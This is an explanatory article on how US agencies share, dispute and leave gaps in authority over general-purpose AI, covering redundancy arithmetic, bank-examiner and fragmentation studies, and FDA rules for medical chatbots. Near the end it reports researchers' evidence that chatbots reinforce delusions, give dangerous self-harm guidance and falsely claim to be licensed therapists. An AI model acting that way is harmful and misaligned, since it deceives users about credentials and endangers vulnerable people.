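# Overlapping authority and turf disputes among the agencies that regulate general-purpose AI

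## Why does one AI model fall under many agencies at once?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. In the United States, separate agencies regulate the fields in which people use these models, such as medicine, banking and telecommunications, but no single agency regulates the models. Because one model can be used in all of these fields, several agencies can claim authority over it at the same time, though on some other matters no agency can.

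An agency's jurisdiction is the set of matters over which a law gives it power to act. A sectoral regulator is an agency whose jurisdiction covers one field. Other countries also regulate AI partly through the laws of particular fields. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 101 governance instruments, of which 25 govern a single sector, such as health, elections or financial services, and include provisions on AI. All 25 come from ten of the twenty jurisdictions. The other ten rely entirely on rules specifically about AI, which apply in every field.

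### The model, the product and the use

Under *Recital 97* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and it must be possible to integrate it into a variety of other systems. *Recital 99* gives large generative models, which produce text, audio, images or video, as the typical example.

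These models are general because of how developers train them, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. A task-specific system learns from examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, so its developer knows its purpose from the start. A general-purpose language model learns by filling in missing words in a very large body of text, and in the process it forms an internal representation of language that is useful for tasks nobody trained it to do.

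The model is the trained network, the product is the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a user interface, and the use is what somebody does with the product. The AI Act's term for the product is "system", and a model alone does not count as one. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company or public body that puts it to a particular use is the deployer. Between them, other firms often adapt the model with further training or build it into software. One company can be both developer and deployer, for example when it offers its own chatbot to the public.

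The separation matters because harm usually occurs when a model is used, while the developer has the most control over the model itself. The developer of a task-specific system tends to work closely with the customer, and both can foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses, and courts are reluctant to hold people liable for harms they could not foresee. A telephone maker, for example, is not sued over a crime that callers planned by phone. Wang and colleagues still would not exempt developers from liability, because developers are few, they can change what they release, and everyone downstream depends on them.

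### Where an agency's power comes from

A US agency has only the powers that Congress has given it by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers the power. Such a statute may let an agency write binding rules, decide cases, investigate companies and punish violations (Sharma and Rozenshtein, *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, 2024). Some agencies have none of these powers, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, which publishes influential technical standards but cannot make a private company follow them.

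The President can set priorities for agencies but has limited ability to move powers between them. The Justice Department itself says the President needs an act of Congress to transfer a duty that Congress gave to a bureau in one department to another department. When Congress gives a power directly to the President, the President can assign it to one officer and later reassign it to another. Courts enforce these limits. A federal appeals court once threw out Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules on what television sets could do with a program after the broadcast ended, because the agency's power covered only the transmission itself.

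Most US claims over AI rest on one of five kinds of legal hook:

- A type of product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one.
- An activity. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, whatever tool the lender uses. The widest hook of this kind belongs to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy.
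- A type of firm. Bank regulators supervise banks, and the FCC regulates carriers, the companies that carry calls for the public.
- An item crossing a border. The Commerce Department can require a license before anyone exports certain goods, software or technology.
- The government's own purchases. A department that buys AI can write conditions into the contract.

A general-purpose model fits none of these neatly. The model alone is hard to call a medical device because its developer did not build it to treat disease. The developer also makes no loans, takes no deposits and carries no calls. Export law applies more easily to a file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) than to an answer sent from a server in Virginia to a user in Paris. Contract terms bind only a developer that wants the government's business. But a hospital, a lender, a bank, a foreign customer and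 a federal department can all use the same model at the same time, and then all five kinds of law apply to someone.

Wang and colleagues are skeptical of the obvious alternative, regulating the model itself. Systems that score borrowers and systems that rank job applicants raise much the same worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover both. But a general-purpose model can write a children's story, a legal brief or computer code, and these uses have no worry in common. They share only technical properties, such as the size of the model or the computing power used to train it, and rules about those properties tend to be broad but shallow.

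The same difficulty affects testing. An examiner can check a loan-scoring system against loans whose outcomes are known, but has no comparable set of known outcomes for a general-purpose model. The model may also behave quite differently once another firm has adapted it. A test of the model alone is therefore weak evidence about the doses that a hospital's product built on it will suggest.

Even so, they would accept rules based on technical properties as a last resort, on three conditions: rules about uses cannot practically deal with the risk; the risk is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. The ability to find software flaws looks like a fair candidate for such a rule, since it comes with the model and anyone with enough access can use it for attacks.

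### Who decides where a power ends

All five grounds for jurisdiction depend on words that Congress mostly wrote before general-purpose models existed. Since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves whether words such as "device" or "export" cover these models, and no longer defer to an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous.

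For forty years courts had followed a rule from a 1984 case, *Chevron*. If a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was permissible, the court had to accept it, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright*, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies act and how courts review them, requires judges to find the best reading themselves. Chief Justice Roberts added that deferring to an agency is perhaps "least appropriate" when the ambiguity concerns the scope of the agency's own power.

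Agencies keep some discretion. Congress can expressly let an agency define a term, or tell it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", and courts then check only whether the agency stayed within the limits of that authority. Judges may also give weight to an agency's view where it draws on the agency's expertise, and they still review its findings of fact with deference. For a dosing chatbot, this roughly means that a court decides whether the software is a device but gives a good deal of weight to the FDA's judgment about whether it is safe.

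The decision makes it harder for an agency to stretch an old, vague phrase to cover a new technology, but it gives courts no way to choose between agencies. If the best reading of one statute gives the FDA power over a product and the best reading of another gives the FTC power over it, both agencies have that power.

The major questions doctrine also limits agencies, because courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency takes on a matter of great economic and political significance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues from this doctrine that agencies can regulate particular uses, such as AI in medical devices, but that none of them has authority to restrict frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before anyone has put them to a use.

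Events in 2026 have cast some doubt on that conclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This shows that the government was willing to act upstream, but it doesn't settle whether a court would agree that it had the power to do so.

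### One chatbot, four uses

Suppose that one chatbot, running on one general-purpose model, suggests a drug dose, screens a loan applicant, places a phone call and finds a flaw in a piece of software. The main federal claims look like this:

| What the chatbot does | US agency with a claim | Legal hook | Whom the claim reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggests a drug dose | FDA | Product: medical device | The company that markets it for medical use; the developer only if it does that itself |
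| Screens a loan applicant | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB); also a bank regulator if the lender is a bank | Activity: lending. Firm: bank | Mainly the deployer, here the lender |
| Places a phone call | FCC | Activity: calling with an artificial voice | The deployer, here the caller |
| Finds a software flaw | National Security Agency (NSA); Justice Department | Voluntary review of models. Activity: computer crime | The developer, if it agrees; the user, if the user breaks in |

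Whether the FDA has authority over the drug-dose claim depends on the product's intended use, which means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labeling. The agency can infer that intent from what the company writes, how the product is designed or how the company distributes it. The same model can therefore be part of a regulated device at one company and part of an unregulated writing assistant at another.

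For the loan and the call, the law regulates what the deployer does. A lender that turns someone down has to give reasons, and it can't pass that duty to the chatbot's developer. A 1991 statute restricts calls that use artificial or prerecorded voices, and the FCC applied it to AI-generated voices in 2024.

The software flaw differs from the other cases because the government's interest is in the model itself. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA determines which models have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold, and these become "covered frontier models". A developer may, but need not, give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory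 license. The compulsory part applies to users, since the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize computer-crime cases against people who use AI to break into systems.

The developer is the only company involved in all four uses, but no agency can compel it to act in any of them simply because it made the model. An agency gains that power when the developer takes on another role, for instance by marketing the chatbot for dosing or placing the calls itself.

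### Overlaps, gaps and turf disputes

An overlap is a matter on which two or more agencies have power to act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, uses the term more loosely, for agencies with similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, object to calling all overlaps "redundant" because the label groups together situations that cause different problems. For AI, three forms are worth separating.

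More than one agency can have the same duty. The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce antitrust law, though only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes 13 agencies, including the FBI, the FTC and the CFPB, whose efforts against consumer scams overlap without a government-wide strategy. The main risks of this overlap are waste and inconsistency.

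In other cases, the agencies have different duties over the same product. The FDA can apply food-safety standards to a crop while the Environmental Protection Agency limits the pesticide residue on it. If the chatbot phones a loan applicant, the FCC looks at whether the person agreed to the call, and the CFPB looks at how the lender reached its decision. Both can do their jobs fully without contradicting each other, but neither examines the whole product.

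Conflicting demands are worse for a company, because complying with one agency's rules may violate another's. Freeman and Rossi describe the federal lands along the US border, where some agencies must patrol and others must protect endangered species that the patrols may disturb. They consider permits that need every agency's consent a particularly acute problem, since any one agency can block the project.

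The clearest conflicts over AI so far are between the federal government and the states. The National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has moved to intervene in litigation against Colorado's rules on algorithmic decisions, so the department may side with a company against a state while other federal lawyers investigate that company. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal agency may preempt (override) state law only within the authority Congress has delegated to it.

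A gap exists where no agency has the power to act, or where the agencies that have the power do not use it. Gaps and overlaps often occur together. Before the 2010 reforms, critics of US financial regulation complained both that federal regulators duplicated one another's work and that some nonbank institutions escaped regulation altogether. The Congressional Research Service points out that Executive Order 14409 could leave a gap because major developers might decline to take part. Agencies can also leave their powers unused because they lack money or staff, or because the administration changes. Sharma and Rozenshtein regard all of these as real constraints on AI oversight.

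A turf dispute is a conflict between agencies over which of them may, must or should lead on a matter. Overlapping authority does not always produce one, because agencies can agree on a lead agency, which takes first responsibility, and that arrangement can last for years. But officials have reasons to resist sharing a field. *When Coordination Occurs* lists what they fear losing: control over issues, prominence, responsibilities and clout. Regulating a frontier model offers plenty of all four, and a statute that gives two agencies power over it often does not specify which one leads.

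## When does shared authority work better than a single regulator?

The main argument for giving several agencies authority over the same matter comes from engineering. An aircraft with three separate hydraulic systems can lose one and keep flying. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication and overlap in public administration on the grounds that if one agency fails, another may still do the job. In Freeman and Rossi's example, a Coast Guard inspector may still find that an offshore drilling rig is unsafe if the federal bureau in charge of drilling fails to enforce its safety standards.

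The objection to shared authority is that duplication wastes money and lets each agency leave the work to the other. The political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished good redundancies from bad ones. They are hard to tell apart, but simple arithmetic helps.

### Three reviewers in numbers

Suppose three agencies review a new product, and each misses a real danger with probability 0.2. If the misses are independent (one agency's miss doesn't make the others more or less likely to miss), all three miss with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Together they let through fewer than one danger in a hundred, compared with one in five for a single agency.

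But reviewers also object to some harmless products. If each of the three does so independently with probability 0.1, and any one of them can block, a harmless product reaches the market with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The group therefore blocks it with probability 0.271, nearly three times the rate for a single reviewer.

How many agencies must object before the product stops matters as much as how many agencies look at it:

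| Rule | A danger gets through | A harmless product stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Three reviewers, any one can block | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| Three reviewers, two must object | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| Three reviewers, all must object | 0.488 | 0.001 |

Requiring two objections leads to fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong rejections than relying on a single reviewer. But agencies with separate statutes don't usually vote, and a project such as a power line across federal land may need every agency's consent.

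The weak point in this argument is the assumption that reviewers miss dangers independently. Suppose half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, for instance because all three agencies rely on the manufacturer's own safety study and the study is wrong. With probability 0.1, the common cause makes all three miss the danger. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability 1/9, which keeps the individual miss rate at 0.2. The joint miss rate is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.101. That is more than twelve times the 0.008 for independent reviewers, and adding more agencies that rely on the same study cannot bring it below 0.1.

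When the reviewers' misses share the common cause, a second reviewer cuts the miss rate from 0.2 to 0.111, and a third only cuts it to 0.101. The third also raises the rate of wrongful blocks from 0.19 to 0.271, if wrongful objections stay independent. If one product in a hundred is dangerous, the third reviewer is worth having only when letting a dangerous product through does at least 810 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. If misses are fully independent, the threshold falls to about 250 times. In either case, a third reviewer might be worth having for a nuclear reactor but probably not for a toaster.

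Agencies that share data or tests act partly as one reviewer because they can miss the same dangers for the same reason. A second agency that gathers its own evidence can add more protection than a more skilled one that doesn't. If one agency misses 20% of dangers and a second independently misses 30%, they both miss the same danger only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), well below the 11.1% for two better reviewers whose errors share a common cause. Sharing tests saves money and spares the company from repeating them, but it makes the agencies less likely to catch dangers the others miss.

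### When each agency leaves the work to the other

The arithmetic so far assumes that an agency works as hard alongside others as it would alone. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) criticizes earlier work for taking agencies' actions as given. In Ting's model, a political principal such as Congress chooses how many agencies will handle a task. The agencies then choose their own policy or effort, and they may want a different policy from the principal. This creates collective-action problems because one agency can do less and rely on another's effort (free-riding).

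For example, suppose a careful review misses 20% of dangers and a careless one misses 60%. Suppose also that stopping a danger gives an agency a benefit of 1, and that the extra work of a careful review is a burden of 0.3. A lone agency will be careful, because care raises its chance of catching the danger from 0.4 to 0.8, and the expected gain of 0.4 is larger than the burden.

A second agency now joins the first and cares just as much about the danger, whichever agency catches it. If its partner is careless, an agency can cut the joint miss rate from 0.36 to 0.12 by being careful, a gain of 0.24. If its partner is careful, the gain is only 0.08. Both gains are smaller than the burden of being careful, which is 0.3, so both agencies are careless and together miss 36% of dangers, compared with 20% when there was only one agency.

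This result depends on the cost of careful review. Below 0.08, both agencies are careful and only 4% of dangers get through. Between 0.08 and 0.24, one agency can be careful while the other is not, and the 12% miss rate is still lower than a single agency's. Free-riding therefore does the most damage when careful review is expensive, as it is when examiners need rare expertise or long tests. An agency that expects blame for its own misses also has a reason to be careful even if its partner is careful too.

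Freeman and Rossi cite Ting's model as showing that redundancy among agencies can help Congress get the policy it wants when the agencies' preferences differ from its own.

The law gives agencies many chances to free-ride on each other. In *Duplicative Delegations*, Marisam (2011) finds separate provisions throughout the United States Code that could reasonably be read as giving the same authority to different agencies. If every agency used all the authority it could claim this way, agencies would often duplicate each other's work and come into conflict. But according to Freeman and Rossi's account of the article, the most common result is abdication, in which an agency does not use the power. Overlapping authority can therefore leave only one agency regulating in practice, or none if every agency assumes that another is acting.

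### Why legislatures divide authority anyway

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in 2006 that overlapping jurisdiction can be useful to a legislature because it makes agencies compete. Competing agencies may produce information that lawmakers would otherwise have to find themselves, and one agency can warn them when another goes wrong.

Overlap can also be necessary to pass a law at all. Freeman and Rossi adapt a 1989 model by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast to vehicle emissions. The House, the Senate and the President disagree about how strict the environmental standard should be and how far to protect established firms. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), acting alone, would choose a policy that at least one of the three likes less than having no new law. So would the highway safety agency, which leans the other way. If both agencies have authority, they may settle on a compromise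 that all three prefer to no law. Lawmakers might therefore vote for shared authority even if nobody thinks two agencies are better at the job. The model doesn't predict that the agencies will reach such a compromise, or show that it would be good policy.

Overlap can also come from legislators' self-interest. Congressional committees oversee particular agencies, and their members gain when those agencies get a share of a new program. Members can claim credit for decisions that please their constituents and blame an agency they don't oversee when something goes wrong. In 2009 the chair of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that the Agriculture Department, rather than the EPA, certify farm emission offsets under a climate bill. Courts can also create overlap. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, which potentially brought the EPA's vehicle rules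 into the same territory as the highway safety agency's fuel-economy rules.

Marisam concludes that Congress generally gives agencies duplicate authority unintentionally or as a side effect of some other aim. This weakens any argument that an overlap must be useful because Congress created it. In most cases nobody weighed the benefit of a second reviewer against the harm of more wrongful objections.

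Some divisions of authority are clearly deliberate, and they work because the agencies do different jobs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration writes workplace safety standards and inspects employers, while a separate commission hears the cases against employers accused of breaking those standards. The split keeps the inspector from judging its own cases, and closer coordination between the two could defeat that purpose.

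### Why agencies fight for some tasks and avoid others

Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) helps explain why agencies sometimes turn down authority, which would be hard to explain if they simply wanted to grow. According to a reader's review on Goodreads, the book argues that agencies mostly want autonomy, meaning the freedom to run their own work without interference, and will refuse tasks that threaten it. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement and organized crime because he feared that this work would corrupt his agents or blur the bureau's focus. In 1947 the Army worked to make its air force a separate service so that it would not come to dominate the rest of the Army.

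Agencies have little autonomy because they answer to several authorities. In a review of Wilson's book, the free-market foundation FEE describes executives who receive conflicting orders from Congress, the President and the courts while fighting to keep their funding and power. When a task needs another agency's consent, they have one more party to satisfy.

On this account, an agency will fight for a task that fits its existing work and that a rival might otherwise control. It will try to avoid a task that brings blame, needs unfamiliar skills or leaves the important decisions to others. That would explain why the same agencies can quarrel over one part of a problem and neglect another.

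But an agency's staff may have different incentives from its head. A 2026 summary of *Regulatory Fragmentation*, a study by the finance scholars Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, reports that federal employees win more promotions when their agency is more active, particularly when it expands into topics outside its core expertise. The summary calls this "empire building", which is close to the motive that Wilson played down. Both accounts could be right, because Hoover bore the risk of a scandal, while an official who moves up to run a new program benefits early and may leave before anything goes wrong.

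### Banks that two regulators examine in turn

US banking offers an unusually good test of whether two regulators apply the same rules in the same way. Comparing supervisors would normally mislead, because banks can choose their charter and a weak bank may look for an easy regulator. But state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. After a 1994 law, the two began taking turns examining many of these banks on a fixed schedule, every 12 months or every 18 for smaller ones.

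*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare ratings of the same bank from 1996 through 2010. Examiners rate a bank's overall condition, including its capital, loan quality and management, from 1 (best) to 5. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination took part in the rotation.

The federal examiners were consistently tougher. When a bank passed from a state to a federal examiner, its rating worsened by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's own ratings. Federal regulators made 62% of all downgrades and 45% of upgrades. On average, ratings worsened after federal examinations and partly recovered after state ones. The gap was widest for the management score, where examiners have the most discretion.

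Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower returns when a federal regulator was in charge, though loan growth didn't change. Some measures began to move in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests some window-dressing.

Tougher supervision isn't necessarily better, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. A bank whose federal ratings exceeded its state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual (higher is worse) was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", with a rating of 4 or 5. States with more bank failures also had a wider gap between federal and state ratings. They take this as a sign that lenient state examiners delayed corrections, but accept that it doesn't prove leniency caused the failures. A banking system that takes useful risks will have some problem banks anyway.

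State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and shortages of money and staff also contributed to their leniency. There was no sign that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them.

The 1994 switch to alternating examinations may be more informative about shared authority than the gap between examiners. Before then, both regulators examined these banks every year. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks that switched with similar national banks and savings institutions, over eight quarters before and after the change. The banks that switched got better ratings, had lower overhead costs and reported fewer bad loans. The researchers interpret this as weaker supervision, assuming that the stricter regulator's view had prevailed when both were present.

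If that is right, taking turns gave up most of the protection a second reviewer provides. Two reviewers who look at the same thing at the same time have two chances to catch a problem, but when they alternate, each review offers only one chance, and the more lenient reviewer does every other review. Oversight by both regulators at once can also fail. A congressional investigation blamed the 2008 failure of Washington Mutual, a savings institution with $300 billion in assets, largely on delayed action and inconsistent oversight by its two federal regulators.

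State supervisors had an interest in these findings, and their professional association, CSBS, sent the researchers comments on an earlier draft (CSBS 2012). Two of the four researchers then worked at Federal Reserve Banks, and the Federal Reserve was one of the regulators being compared. The fixed examination schedule gives some protection against bias from either side. Because of it, the finding that ratings differed is much more secure than the explanation for later bank failures.

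### Firms that answer to several agencies

The banking study compares two regulators, while *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) covers companies across the economy. It finds that when more federal agencies oversee the same topic, companies have higher costs, lower productivity and profits, and slower growth. Fewer firms enter the industry, and small firms are more likely to leave.

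They began with the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, from 1994 to 2019. A computer program sorted the text into 100 topics according to which words tend to appear together. For each topic and year, they worked out what share of the words each agency had written and calculated

fragmentation = 1 − (sum of the squared shares).

A topic scores 0 if one agency writes everything about it. If one agency writes three quarters and another writes one quarter, the score is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. Nuclear materials scored roughly that, while freedom of information, which concerns almost every agency, scored about 0.95. A company's exposure is the average of the topic scores, weighted by the share of its annual report that deals with each topic. If half the report is about a topic scoring 0.4 and half is about one scoring 0.8, the company's exposure is 0.6.

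The final sample has 60,573 company-years. The 2022 working version of *Regulatory Fragmentation* gives these effects for a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure:

- Overhead costs rise by 3.8% of a standard deviation, which works out at about one dollar for every hundred dollars of assets.
- Productivity falls by 3.2% of a standard deviation.
- Return on assets falls by 4.7% to 5% of a standard deviation.
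- Sales grow 4.2% more slowly in the following year.

These estimates account for the total amount of regulation on a firm's topics, the number of topics it deals with and lasting differences between firms. They also compare firms within the same industry and year. That rules out many other explanations, but companies weren't randomly assigned to more or fewer regulators, so the evidence of cause is weaker than in the bank rotation. The measure is also rather indirect, because two agencies may write a lot about the same topic without ever making demands of the same company.

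Kalmenovitz and colleagues attribute more of the burden to inconsistent rules than to duplicate ones. Their evidence is that fragmentation does less harm where agencies write documents jointly, one of several ways they coordinate. The estimated effect on overhead costs falls from 0.545 to 0.432 for firms whose topics are mostly covered by joint documents. Inconsistency therefore seems to matter, but a drop of about a fifth leaves most of the effect in place and doesn't establish that inconsistency is the larger part of the cost.

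Freeman and Rossi describe the theory that shared authority makes regulatory capture harder because companies must lobby several agencies. Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. One finding is that firms with more fragmented regulation spent less on lobbying, perhaps because each dollar bought less influence, as the theory predicts. But lower spending doesn't show that the resulting rules were better for the public.

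Later studies found other effects on firms. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) links fragmented regulation to higher effective tax rates among publicly traded companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* describes it as deterring marginal takeovers and screening deals. Whether such effects are bad depends on whose interests you consider. Higher taxes cost companies money but raise government revenue, and some of the deterred takeovers may have been bad ones.

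The largest gap in the evidence on both banks and firms is that nobody counted the harms a second agency prevented. If an extra reviewer keeps a dangerous product off the market, the lost sales appear in the company's accounts, but there is no record of the injuries prevented. Kalmenovitz and colleagues caution that their results are not conclusive about whether federal regulation works. Agarwal and colleagues track bank distress, but they can't tell how many failures two examiners prevented that one would not have. A direct test would compare accidents among similar products, some with one reviewer and some with two. The end of joint bank examinations came close to such an experiment, but the comparison covered ratings and balance sheets over two years, which is too short to show many failures.

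## How do health regulators divide a chatbot that gives medical advice?

Two US health agencies seldom review the same chatbot. The FDA judges medical products, state boards license the people who practice medicine, the federal health department's privacy office enforces privacy rules for medical records, and Medicare decides what it will pay for. This division spares companies much of the duplication that other industries complain about. But a chatbot can go unreviewed if its maker doesn't sell it as a medical product, seek a license for it, handle records for a hospital or bill an insurer.

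### The device test, step by step

Regulators first consider a product's intended use. Federal law defines a medical device, roughly, as a product intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the body in some other way. If its maker has no such intention, the product is not a medical device.

The second step is a set of exclusions that Congress added in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, including one for wellness software. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that software is not a device if its sole purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists weight control, relaxation and stress management among the claims a wellness product can make. In January 2026 the FDA widened its wellness policy to cover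 some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose, provided they are low-risk and intended solely for wellness.

Another exclusion is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide on a patient's care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
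2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

For a chatbot whose maker does intend one of these uses, the results are roughly as follows:

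| What the chatbot does | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps a healthy user relax | Not a device | Wellness exclusion |
| Lists asthma drugs for a doctor and shows the guideline behind them | Not a device | Meets all four conditions |
| Gives a doctor one antibiotic, when only one is appropriate | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Fails condition 3, but the FDA makes an allowance |
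| Warns a doctor of a heart attack in the next 24 hours | Device | Too urgent for the doctor to review the basis |
| Interprets a scan | Device | Processes a medical image |
| Recommends a drug to a patient | Device | The user is not a health professional |

The allowance for a single recommendation came with the January 2026 revision. Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the FDA was imposing conditions that arguably weren't in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The allowance protects a company less than an exclusion does, because the FDA can withdraw it by changing its policy. Before bringing excluded software back under device law, the health secretary must find that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health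 consequences and must take public comment.

Condition 4 is probably the hardest for a general-purpose model to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it relied on and how well the software performed in clinical studies. That is manageable for a program that applies one treatment guideline, but much harder for a model trained on a huge, varied body of text.

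Then-FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January changes to the decision-support and wellness policies as a way to promote AI innovation. The agency issued both without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size.

### Why a general-purpose chatbot escapes

The last row of the table does not cover a general-purpose chatbot merely because it has told someone what to take for a headache. The first step is to determine whether the product has a medical purpose. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot offers it for writing, coding and answering questions, and tells users that it is no substitute for a doctor. Without a medical purpose, the chatbot is not a device, so there is no need to consider the exclusions. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently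 fall under the FDA's purview.

Suppose two people with diabetes ask how to change their insulin dose. One uses an app sold for this purpose, and the other uses a general-purpose chatbot that runs on the same model. They may get identical answers, but only the app's maker needs the FDA's permission to sell its product.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, would rank each function of a device by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even if the software only supplies information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice any less directive. So a company's statement about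 a product's purpose can keep it from being regulated by the FDA as a device, but a similar warning counts for little once the product is regulated.

The FDA's discussion paper does not change the line between device and non-device functions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA did not say which functions are devices, the question many developers most need answered. The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

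There is a reasonable case for this boundary. A medical encyclopedia isn't a device either, and nobody could run clinical studies on every health question a general-purpose chatbot might receive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to keep the word "device" within its statutory definition. However, Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Unlike an encyclopedia, a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person's symptoms, and patients usually can't check what it tells them.

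The FDA could test the boundary of its authority without a new law. For instance, it could treat advertisements that promote a chatbot's skill at diagnosis as evidence that the maker intends it for medical use.

### Therapy chatbots and the wellness line

The wellness exclusion is hardest to apply in mental health. Helping someone manage stress is wellness and treating depression is medicine, but a user can move from one to the other in a single conversation. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, raised this objection with the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on November 6, 2025.

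The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, and its chair opened by excluding broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The members considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records their advice that a clinician should examine the patient first, that the label should make clear that the therapist is not human, and that the app could have a single button for reaching emergency help. Members were more worried about versions for moderate or severe depression than about versions for mild symptoms. For versions that would diagnose and treat people without a clinician, they wanted long, high-quality trials run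 by independent investigators.

Several members of the public spoke about the tools the chair had set aside. Two researchers, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance on self-harm, and noted that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which sells the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of such products. Specialized tools may also help people. In a randomized trial, Therabot, a Dartmouth chatbot trained on expert-written therapy dialogues, improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

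The committee gave sensible advice about a kind of product that hardly existed. At the time, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 devices with AI, none of which used generative AI for mental health. Yet nearly a quarter of people who use language models have used one for mental health, according to a study that MedTech Dive cites.

In September 2026 a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had still not authorized any generative AI device. That seems to conflict with the FDA's clearance of UpDoc's diabetes software on December 23, 2025. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that UpDoc calls it the first cleared software in which patients interact directly with a language model. Perhaps the FDA does not regard the product as a generative AI device because of how it works. Innolitics describes a language model that handles the conversation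 and a fixed protocol underneath, and the software carries out a treatment plan specified by the patient's clinician.

### Privacy, deception, payment and licenses

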